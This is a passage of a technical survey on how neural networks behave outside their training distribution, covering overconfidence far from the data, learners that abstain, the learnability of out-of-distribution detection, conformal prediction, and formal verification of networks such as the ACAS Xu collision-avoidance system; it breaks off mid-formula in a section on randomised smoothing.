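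Finding the shortest route through a road network is a more useful example. The shortest distance to a town is the smallest total, across its neighbours, of the shortest distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which apply the same small networks at every node and combine the results from that node's neighbours. If the architecture combines them by taking the minimum, the small networks only have to learn addition, which is linear. Such networks worked well on graphs and road lengths unlike those in training, provided the training graphs were neither too sparse nor too dense. Networks that added the results did much worse.

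Changing the inputs can have the same effect. To predict the motion of bodies under gravity, Xu and colleagues computed the pull between each pair in advance and supplied it as an input. This added no information, but it left only linear steps to learn, and extrapolation improved. They proved their general hypothesis only for the simplified task of finding the largest number of connections of any node in a graph. The method also requires knowing which non-linearity the task needs.

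### High confidence in almost every direction

A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and usually converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function,

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that straight continuation makes the network's confidence in some class approach 100% as almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$. The theorem needs only that no two classes' scores have identical weights within a region, a condition they think hardly ever fails in a normally trained network.

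In the proof, $\alpha x$ moves along a straight path as $\alpha$ grows and, because the regions are convex, eventually stays in one of them. There, each score has the form $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, with fixed weights $v_k$ and a fixed constant $a_k$. For almost every $x$, one class has a larger rate $v_k\cdot x$ than all the others, so its lead over each of them grows linearly with $\alpha$. The softmax depends only on these leads. With ten classes, a lead of 5 over each rival gives 94% confidence, and a lead of 10 gives 99.96%. The proof does not show that the winning class is correct, and the input may not have a correct class.

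Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to tame overconfidence, only postpones the effect to a larger $\alpha$.

Images are a partial exception, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the construction on random noise. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5. For three networks trained on colour images, it ranged from 8.1 to 28.1. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers forced them back into it, each of the four networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

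They also retrained the networks to give every class equal confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The median factor rose to $3\times10^{15}$ for the digit network but stayed at 9.9 for a network trained on 100 classes of photographs. Retraining can move overconfidence much farther from the training data, but the theorem still applies to the new weights.

### Remedies that come with a proof

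Changing the architecture can guarantee low confidence far from the training data. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) averaged the classifier's confidences with an even split across all classes. The weights come from two density estimates, one for the training images and one for a broad collection of other images. Both are sums of Gaussians, and those for the other images are wider, so the even split dominates far from the data. The proof gives an explicit distance beyond which no class among $M$ gets more than $(1+\epsilon)/M$, or 11% for ten classes and $\epsilon=0.1$. The method can also certify low confidence throughout a region around a given input. The averaging never changes which class ranks first. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) makes confidence fall by combining the classifier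 with a second network that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the network's single set of weights with an approximate Gaussian distribution over weights. They proved that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence, even when only the last layer's weights are given a distribution. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the confidence still need not fall all the way to an even split between the classes.

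Rashid and colleagues add a "none of these" class whose score grows with the squares of the last hidden layer's values. The ordinary scores grow only in proportion to those values, so the extra class has the highest score far enough from the data in almost every direction. If an ordinary score grows as $t$ and the extra one as $t^2/100$, the extra score is higher once $t$ exceeds 100. The proof guarantees nothing before that point, and for unfamiliar inputs nearer the data the method relies on training with examples of such inputs.

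Rashid and colleagues also note that many networks already contain a safeguard, layer normalisation. It rescales a layer's values, separately for each input, to a standard average and spread, which keeps everything computed afterwards within bounds. Batch normalisation does not, because it uses averages from the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied networks that output a number rather than a class. They proved that if an infinitely wide network has one such layer and is trained to convergence, its expected output, averaged over random starting weights, stays below a finite bound for every input. Without the layer, some training sets make a ReLU network's expected output grow without limit. The printed formula for the bound appears to need correcting, since it grows with the square root of the largest training label,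 while the expected output is proportional to the labels. The corrected bound is still finite. Ziomek and colleagues also show that no single bound covers every setting of the weights that fits the data equally well, so the result depends on how training works.

### The claim that only exact representations extrapolate

In a September 2026 preprint, Rocha and colleagues propose that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that produced the data. The model's parts and operations must correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree by construction on every admissible input. For $x^2$, a program that multiplies $x$ by itself meets this standard, but a chain of straight segments does not, however closely it fits the curve.

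Their main evidence is the contrast between $x^2$ and $|x|$. The graph of $|x|$ is two straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly, and one trained on an interval around the kink extrapolates with almost no error. Accurate extrapolation also requires data that determine which of the representable functions is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data from only three teeth do not determine the other forty-seven.

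An older experiment shows how much depends on this extra condition. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. Copying is linear, so the network could represent it exactly. But even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training data fitted both "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit and write 0". Given odd numbers, the network typically still wrote 0 as the last digit, turning 1111 into 1110.

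The claim that only exactness will do seems too strong to us. For example, a network might only need to decide whether $x^2$ exceeds ¼. To the right of the data, our idealised network outputs $2x-1$, which is above ¼ for every $x$ beyond 1, and the left side mirrors this. Its answers are therefore right at any distance from the data, even though it does not compute $x^2$. Rocha and colleagues set a stricter test by requiring exact agreement under shifts that an adversary chooses. An adversary could still concentrate the inputs around $x=½$, where a slightly misplaced threshold causes errors, but those errors lie inside the training range. The theorem on sparse rules also guarantees a low error after some shifts without requiring an exact rule. Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem. They also restrict the prediction of unbounded error to networks with unbounded outputs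 and no normalisation, because other researchers have found networks that drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs.

### Whether anyone can recognise exactness

A network's training loss does not show whether it has found the true function. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on 1,200 values of $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, then tested them at distances up to 4. Across a range of starting weights, networks built from sine units had training losses roughly 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. Their errors at the new distances were still between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. The target stays between −1 and 1, so always predicting 0 would have given a smaller error. Comparing networks did not help much either, because the disagreement among six of them was only about a quarter of their error.

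A search through explicit formulas did much better. It recovered $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ from the same kind of data, with a residual about thirty orders of magnitude smaller than that of the best formula not equivalent to it. Removing the sine from the list of permitted operations raised the best residual to 0.022, a sign that something was missing. This test covers only formulas that the list allows, and the list left out any grue-like formula that matches the sine up to a distance of 2.2 and changes afterwards.

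We can compute every straight piece of a small ReLU network from its weights, so we know its output everywhere. If the network was trained on $|x|$ and its outer slope is 1.001, it will be off by about 1,000 at $x=1{,}000{,}000$. But calculating this error requires the true function, which is unknown in most applications.

A network's behaviour far from the data can therefore be fully known and still be wrong. When Ziomek and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve, the ordinary network continued in a straight line and the networks with layer normalisation levelled off. Their theory accounts for both outcomes, though neither follows the curve. Knowing the behaviour can still be useful, as in their example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. If a scene is brighter than any in training, a sufficiently low bound on the voltage could prevent a dangerous movement, even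 if the voltage is wrong for the task.

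## Learners that may refuse to predict

The impossibility results for learners assumed that a learner must answer every input, but many systems can decline and pass the case to a person. In the red-pixel example, a learner that refuses every yellow-pixel photograph makes no mistakes in either world. Refusing everything also avoids mistakes, so a useful guarantee must limit refusals as well as errors.

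### Rejecting individual inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) bounds errors under the distribution in use, $Q$, and refusals under the training distribution, $P$. No learner can also guarantee few refusals under $Q$, because every input in use might be of a kind that training never covered. The paper's learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It outputs a rule $h$ and the set of inputs on which it will apply $h$. The paper assumes that one rule $f$, from a known class $\mathcal{H}$, gives the correct labels under both $P$ and $Q$.

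Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains $h$ on the labelled examples as usual. It then searches $\mathcal{H}$ for a rule that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs from use. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two rules disagree and repeats the search with the remaining inputs. It stops when it finds no such rule. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all the inputs from use, so with $\epsilon = 5\%$ there are fewer than 20 rounds.

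When the algorithm stops, $h$ is wrong on at most $\epsilon$ of the remaining inputs. The true rule $f$ is in $\mathcal{H}$ and agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so if $h$ were wrong on more than $\epsilon$ of the remaining inputs, the search would have found $f$ (or a rule that disagrees with $h$ even more) and the algorithm would not have stopped. Refusals under $P$ stay rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example, and fresh inputs from $P$ follow the same distribution as the training examples.

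Suppose the true rule answers "yes" between two unknown points on a line. The training examples between 4 and 6 are all "yes", and those below 2 or above 9 are all "no". One end point must then lie between 2 and 4, and the other between 6 and 9. If many inputs in deployment fall in those gaps, Rejectron refuses them and answers the others. In the red-pixel example, if $\mathcal{H}$ contains both the plain rule and the switching rule, Rejectron refuses every photograph with a yellow pixel.

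The unlabelled inputs are essential here. A spammer who finds one image that a classifier gets wrong can send it thousands of times. No single copy looks suspicious, but Rejectron can detect the large number of copies. One version of the guarantee covers an attacker who knows $h$ and chooses the whole batch. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of the algorithm that ignores training labels was highly accurate on the letters it kept, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

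If $\mathcal{H}$ has VC dimension $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner gives wrong answers on at most $2\epsilon^*$ of inputs in use and refuses at most $\epsilon^*$ of inputs from $P$, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals on a line, which have VC dimension 2, the formula requires about 80,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones to limit errors to 10% and refusals to 5% at 95% confidence. For a VC dimension of one million, it requires about 83 billion of each. A more basic problem is that many deep networks can fit almost any labels, so the search could find a network that matches $h$ on the training data and disagrees with it on every input from use. Rejectron would then refuse the whole batch even if the distribution had not shifted.

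The learner's refusal rate in use depends on the shift. If no input is more than $w$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, the refusal rate under $Q$ is at most $w$ times the rate under $P$. For the earlier shift from photographs to cartoons, $w$ is 9, so a 1% refusal rate in training would become at most 9%. There is no limit on the refusal rate for inputs outside the support of $P$.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since it must find the best-fitting rule in $\mathcal{H}$ for awkward, artificially labelled data. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced this search with an easier task. Their algorithm separates the inputs that $h$ labels 0 from those it labels 1, and within each group trains classifiers to pick out inputs that clearly come from $Q$. They also found evidence that the problem stays hard even for very simple rules.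 An efficient method for conjunctions, such as "fever and cough and no rash", would give an efficient way to learn any "or" of such conjunctions, which researchers have sought for decades.

### A verdict on the whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtained faster algorithms by making a single decision about the whole distribution in use. Their learner also receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from use. It runs a test on them and either rejects or accepts, and if it accepts it outputs a rule. It must satisfy two conditions:

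- **Soundness.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner accepts, its rule has an error of at most $\epsilon$ in use.
- **Completeness.** If the inputs in use have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Soundness holds for any distribution of inputs during use. Completeness applies only when the inputs have not shifted, so the learner may reject a harmless shift. For example, it may refuse yellow-pixel photographs in the plain world, even though the network would have classified them all correctly.

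The probability in the soundness condition covers the whole procedure, including the cases in which the learner rejects. With $\delta = 1\%$, a harmful distribution may pass once in a hundred attempts. Someone who keeps submitting fresh batches from it until one passes will eventually get an acceptance, but that acceptance is no evidence that the learner's predictions are accurate.

The number of samples needed to check that the training and test inputs have the same distribution can grow exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues compare only moments, which are averages of features and of products of features. The degree of a moment is the number of features multiplied together, counting repeats. Their basic algorithm estimates every moment of the test inputs up to a chosen degree and rejects if any differs too much from its value in training. Otherwise, it fits a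 polynomial to the training labels and predicts labels from the polynomial's sign.

Suppose there are 100 features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and in training they behave like independent coin tosses. The learner fits a weighted sum of the features, and each of its weights is 0.01 too high, so its output is wrong by $0.01(x_1+\dots+x_{100})$. The average squared error in training is $0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$, which is small because the terms mostly cancel.

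Now suppose that in use all 100 features always have the same sign. Each feature still averages 0, so checking features one at a time does not reveal the change. But the terms no longer cancel, so the output is wrong by exactly 1 on every input, and the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. The moments of degree two do reveal the change, because the average of $x_1x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, as do the averages for the other 4,949 pairs. If all these averages had stayed at 0, the average squared error would have stayed at 0.01, whatever else had changed about the inputs.

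The general proof uses the same fact. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match to a high enough degree, two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the data seen in use.

The true rule is usually not a polynomial, so the proof needs two polynomials that bound it, one never above the rule and the other never below it. The average squared gap between them must be small in training. Because the gap is itself a polynomial, matching moments keep it small in use. The true rule lies between the two polynomials on every input, so both also stay close to it on average in use. An approximation that was good only on training inputs would not guarantee this.

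The degree of the moments that the test checks has to suit the class of rules. Suppose three features behave like independent coin tosses with values 1 and -1 in training, but in use the third always equals the product of the other two. Every moment of degree one or two is unchanged, so a test that checks only those accepts. This is harmless for rules that low-degree polynomials sandwich closely, but a rule that multiplies all three features now always outputs 1. Raising the degree catches the change but requires checking more moments. With 100 features, there are 3.9 million products of four different features.

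Klivans and colleagues found efficient learners for several classes, including linear rules and small decision trees, when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or behave like independent coin tosses. For linear rules with a threshold of zero, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and in $1/\epsilon$. But for convex regions in $m$ dimensions, they proved that any learner of this kind needs time exponential in $m$, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt{m}$.

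These error bounds assume that some rule in the class fits the labels in both distributions. If none does, the bound gains a term proportional to $\lambda$, the joint error from the domain-adaptation bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this term. The test uses only inputs, so passing it does not show that $\lambda$ is small.

### The extension to neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the method to networks that output a number. Their results cover networks of any fixed depth whose units are Lipschitz, meaning that a unit's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. ReLU and sigmoid units both qualify. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error in use is at most

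$$\mathrm{opt} + \lambda + \epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is again the lowest training error in the class and $\lambda$ the best joint error.

The method uses a kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The learner draws reference inputs from training and from use, and uses an input's similarity to each of them as a feature. It fits a weighted sum of these similarities to the training labels. Then, on fresh samples, it finds the weighted sum whose average square grows most from training to use, and rejects if that growth exceeds a small margin. In the example with 100 features, the plain sum $x_1+\dots+x_{100}$ has an average square of 100 in training and 10,000 in use, so such a check would reject. The learner also rejects if any sampled input from use lies outside a ball that contains all the training inputs.

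The fastest running times require training inputs that are bounded and hypercontractive. Roughly, hypercontractive means that no combination of the kernel's features is nearly always tiny but very occasionally huge. Without this condition, two samples from the same distribution could differ enough to fail the test. The running times are listed below for $m$ input features, labels between $-M$ and $M$, $k$ units in the first hidden layer and $t$ layers of weights, with the network's other parameters bounded by constants.

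| Network | Running time for bounded training inputs |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | polynomial in $m$, $M$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| A single ReLU | polynomial in $m$ and $M$, times $2^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Sigmoid network of depth $t$ | polynomial in $m$ and $M$, times $2^{O((\log 1/\epsilon)^{t-1})}$ |
| Network of depth $t$ with any 1-Lipschitz units | polynomial in $m$ and $M$, times $2^{\tilde{O}(k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon)}$ |

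The method also works for unbounded training inputs if the probability of extreme values falls faster than exponentially, as in a Gaussian distribution. The running time is then $m$ raised to a power that grows with the size of the network and the accuracy required.

The inputs in use can have any distribution, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit on large labels there is necessary, and that bounding the average of some power of the labels higher than the square is enough. To see why a limit is necessary, suppose one feature is always 0 in training, and in use it equals one million once in a trillion inputs and 0 otherwise. The correct output for those rare inputs is either always $+1{,}000{,}000$ or always $-1{,}000{,}000$. In either case some linear rule fits perfectly, so $\mathrm{opt}$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.

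A learner with a million unlabelled inputs will almost certainly never see a rare one. Its data then look exactly as if nothing had shifted, so completeness requires it to accept. But whatever it predicts for the rare inputs, it is off by at least a million in one of the two worlds. Its root-mean-square error in that world is at least $\sqrt{10^{-12}} \times 10^6 = 1$. The average squared label is only 1, so a bound on it does not exclude this case. A modest bound on the average fourth power of the label would exclude it, because that average is a trillion.

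This guarantee is far from applicable to deployed networks. For a general network with 100 units in its first hidden layer, three layers of weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exponent in the last row of the table is about 40,000 before constants and logarithms, so running times are practical only for the smallest architectures. The learner also outputs its own sum of similarities, so the guarantee does not apply to an already trained network. We could try to transfer it by measuring how much that network's outputs differ from the learner's on unlabelled inputs from deployment, and adding the difference to the bound. We think this could work in principle, but only if the learner's own rule is accurate, which is doubtful for photographs or text.

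### Detectors that have seen only familiar inputs

An OOD detector has a harder task, because it must usually judge each input on arrival, without a sample from use. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, sort existing detectors into four families. Some use the classifier's own scores, such as its highest confidence, although that confidence can approach 100% far from the data. Others estimate how common such inputs were in training, measure the distance to training examples, or check how well a second network can reconstruct the input. (Mechanistic anomaly detection would instead look for unusual computation inside the network.)

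Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any such method can be guaranteed to work. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs in use are unfamiliar. A detector that wrongly rejects a share $R^{\mathrm{in}}$ of familiar inputs and wrongly accepts a share $R^{\mathrm{out}}$ of unfamiliar ones has a total error of

$$R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)R^{\mathrm{in}} + \alpha R^{\mathrm{out}}.$$

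Detection is learnable if, given enough familiar examples, a single method gets as close as we like to the best possible error for every pair of distributions under consideration and every $\alpha$.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, this is impossible. Suppose that half the familiar inputs and half the unfamiliar ones are blurred images that nobody can tell apart, and that the rest are easy. The best detector accepts every blurred image when $\alpha$ is 10% and rejects them all when $\alpha$ is 90%, with an error of 5% in each case. But the training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both cases and can't be used to estimate $\alpha$. Rejecting the blurred images when $\alpha$ is 10%, or accepting them when it is 90%, gives an error of 45%. Deciding by coin toss whether to accept each blurred image gives 25% in both cases. Any detector's errors in the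 two cases add up to at least 50%, so one of them is at least 25% where 5% was possible, however many training examples there are.

In general, the expected error of any method is a linear function of $\alpha$, because the method cannot adjust to $\alpha$. The best possible error is zero if all inputs are familiar, approaches zero as nearly all become unfamiliar, and is positive in between. A linear function cannot match this curve, so no single method achieves the best possible error at every $\alpha$.

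Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the argument depends on the learner not knowing $\alpha$. A learner that knows $\alpha$ can sometimes match the best policy despite the overlap. Even the best policy may be poor, though. In this example, it has a 25% error rate when $\alpha$ is 50%.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that detectors built from fully connected ReLU networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case large enough networks suffice. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the theorem guarantees success only as the number of examples grows without limit. If those images were divided at random into familiar and unfamiliar halves, a learner could only guess about any image it had not already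 seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUC, a common measure of how often a detector ranks a familiar input above an unfamiliar one.

Assumptions about geometry give better results. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, a detector can accept exactly those inputs within $\tau$ of some training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the number of examples needed has a fixed limit if the familiar inputs occupy a region of known maximum width, though this limit can be very large. If the familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, covering it with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least 3.9 billion examples. They also prove that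 detection is learnable without a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs if either distribution has a density that changes smoothly at a known rate.

In 2025 Garov and Chaudhuri wrote that practical detectors of unfamiliar inputs work reasonably well on benchmarks, but that theory generally does not explain why. They suspect that the benchmarks have structure that makes detection easier and that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic. Many benchmarks pair very different data, such as handwritten digits and photographs of textures, while harder ones pair two sets of similar photographs. An attacker, however, can deliberately search for the worst case. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors of manipulated inputs and got past all of them. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether the classifier is right, because a network may classify an unfamiliar input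 correctly and a familiar one wrongly.

### Sets of labels and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can build its label sets from 99 labelled calibration examples that were not used in training. Each example gets a score for how badly its correct label fits the input, according to the network, and the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the method outputs every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains the correct label with probability at least 90%. This holds for a network of any size or quality, though a bad network gives large sets.

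The guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, so it can fail when the distribution shifts. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of photographs and 45% of cartoons. Coverage is 90% when one input in ten is a cartoon, but falls to 50% when nine in ten are.

A weighted version restores the 90% guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each calibration example by its density ratio. In this example, every cartoon would count nine times and every photograph one ninth of a time, which raises the threshold. The method needs the ratio for the new input as well as for each calibration example, and errors in estimating these ratios weaken the guarantee. For a yellow-pixel photograph the ratio is infinite, so the method can maintain the guarantee only by answering "cat or dog".

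## Verified aircraft networks and certified image classifiers

In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved that a set of neural networks for keeping drones away from other aircraft would never make certain mistakes within entire regions of their input space, each containing infinitely many inputs. The proofs required no data from deployment and no assumptions about the input distribution, so within those regions they apply equally to encounters that were common in training and those that never appeared in it.

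The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that ACAS Xu had looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes. Each handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and selects the one with the lowest score.

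Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Distances and angles vary continuously, so the system could still give faulty advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten requirements as formulas and gave them to a program, Reluplex, which tries to prove each requirement or find an input that violates it. Two requirements state that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in given situations with the intruder directly ahead, and Reluplex proved each of them for 42 networks. For one network, it proved that a nearby intruder approaching from the left always produces the advice "strong right". The longest job took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

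Reluplex also found violations. One network should have answered either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" throughout a region, but for one input it gave neither answer and contradicted the original table. Another requirement failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex gave a definite result. The researchers later judged that behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour their previous advice, so the fault was in the formula used to state the requirement.

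The tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each within a 116-second limit. The requirement held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

### Why the aircraft networks suited proof

Each input to an ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as five ranges of numbers. The geometry of that situation largely determines which advice is unacceptable. The networks are also small, with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights each. Other control problems share these features. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, tools must determine whether a safety condition holds throughout a bounded set of physical states. Its networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to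 4,000 weights. The best tools settled all 12 cases, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

The valid inputs are harder to define when they come from a camera. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a photograph. The aircraft's position is easy to limit to within 10 metres of the centre line, and its heading to within 15 degrees of the line's direction. But the network must also cope with irregular lighting, different runways and objects that nobody can list beforehand, and no simple formula defines the set of pixel values that show a runway.

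Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only the advice the networks give. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

### How a verifier works

A small network shows the method. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

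Suppose that we want to prove that $y$ is never negative.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper limit through every operation. The sum $a+b$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference $a-b$ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives limits of −1 and 2 for $y$. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic does not account for both ReLUs depending on the same inputs. An output of −1, for example, would require $a+b=0$ and $a-b=1$ at once, so $a$ would have to be both 0 and 1.

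A better method keeps the limits as formulas in $a$ and $b$. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ never exceeds $(s+1)/2$, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Therefore

$$y \ge (a+b) - \frac{(a-b)+1}{2} = \frac{a+3b-1}{2} \ge -\frac{1}{2}.$$

The lower limit has risen from −1 to −½. The computation this method needs grows only in proportion to the number of weights, so it works on fairly large networks, but here it still does not settle the question.

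To complete the proof, we split on the sign of $a-b$. If $a \ge b$, the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so $y = (a+b)-(a-b) = 2b$, which lies between 0 and 2. If $a < b$, the second ReLU outputs 0, so $y = a+b$, which also lies between 0 and 2. The two cases cover every input. We don't need to split on the first ReLU because $a+b$ is never negative.

Each additional ReLU whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Reluplex does better than the worst case by delaying its splits. It temporarily lets some ReLUs hold inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits only on a ReLU it has already repaired several times. Each split also tightens the limits on other ReLUs, and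 splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the signs of the rest.

Today's leading verifiers compute linear bounds for a whole region and, if those are inconclusive, split the region and try again on each part.

### How large a network can be

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 the main track alone had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

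The largest network that the 2026 competition set was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its 18 questions range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to all 150,528 colour values of an image. On two much smaller classifiers, with 2.5 million and 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties, refuted 33 and left 40 open. Its own developers had proposed this benchmark and had removed the easiest questions from it. The competition also included two vision transformers, relatives of the networks behind language models. Their designers cut them down to between 68,000 and 76,000 weights to make proofs more feasible. (Other researchers reduce the work by applying verifiers to simplified interpretations of a network, or by basing the proof on its mechanism.)

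The size of a verified network matters less than it seems if the proof covers only a tiny region of inputs. One benchmark tests classifiers with up to 7.4 million weights on images from an indoor robot's camera. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions, 93 of them with proofs, but the proofs cover only camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

For image classifiers, the usual region is the set of slightly altered copies of one photograph, and a proof that they all get the same label is a certificate for that photograph. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for seven-layer networks whose training was designed to make certificates easier to find:

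| Photographs | Largest change to each value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 2 of 255 levels | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 8 of 255 levels | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 1 of 255 levels | 41.21% | 27.81% |

This robustness comes with lower accuracy, even on unaltered images. The ten-class network that Bazinet and colleagues tested with their generalisation bounds classified about 94% of ordinary test photographs correctly, more than any network in the table.

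Some benchmarks use more natural regions. In one, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers and draws the digit with a slant. A verifier checks a classifier on every image the generator can produce as those numbers vary within set limits. Six programs settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover images that look quite different from the original, but only images this generator can draw.

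A benchmark for text has a similar gap. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights uses 30 of these numbers to decide, for instance, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each region is a box drawn around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new rewording might produce numbers outside the box.

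Verification software can also make mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An unfinished new tool accounted for 955 of the 1,135 such cases, and the winner for one. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although real networks round at every step. Reluplex rounds its own calculations too, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its proofs therefore fall short of a full guarantee. The competition's organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

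### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides certificates for networks of any size because it does not analyse the weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of an image and runs the network on the noisy copy. It repeats this many times and outputs the most common label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

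Let $p$ be the probability of the most common label. The smoothed classifier then provably gives the same label to every image within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

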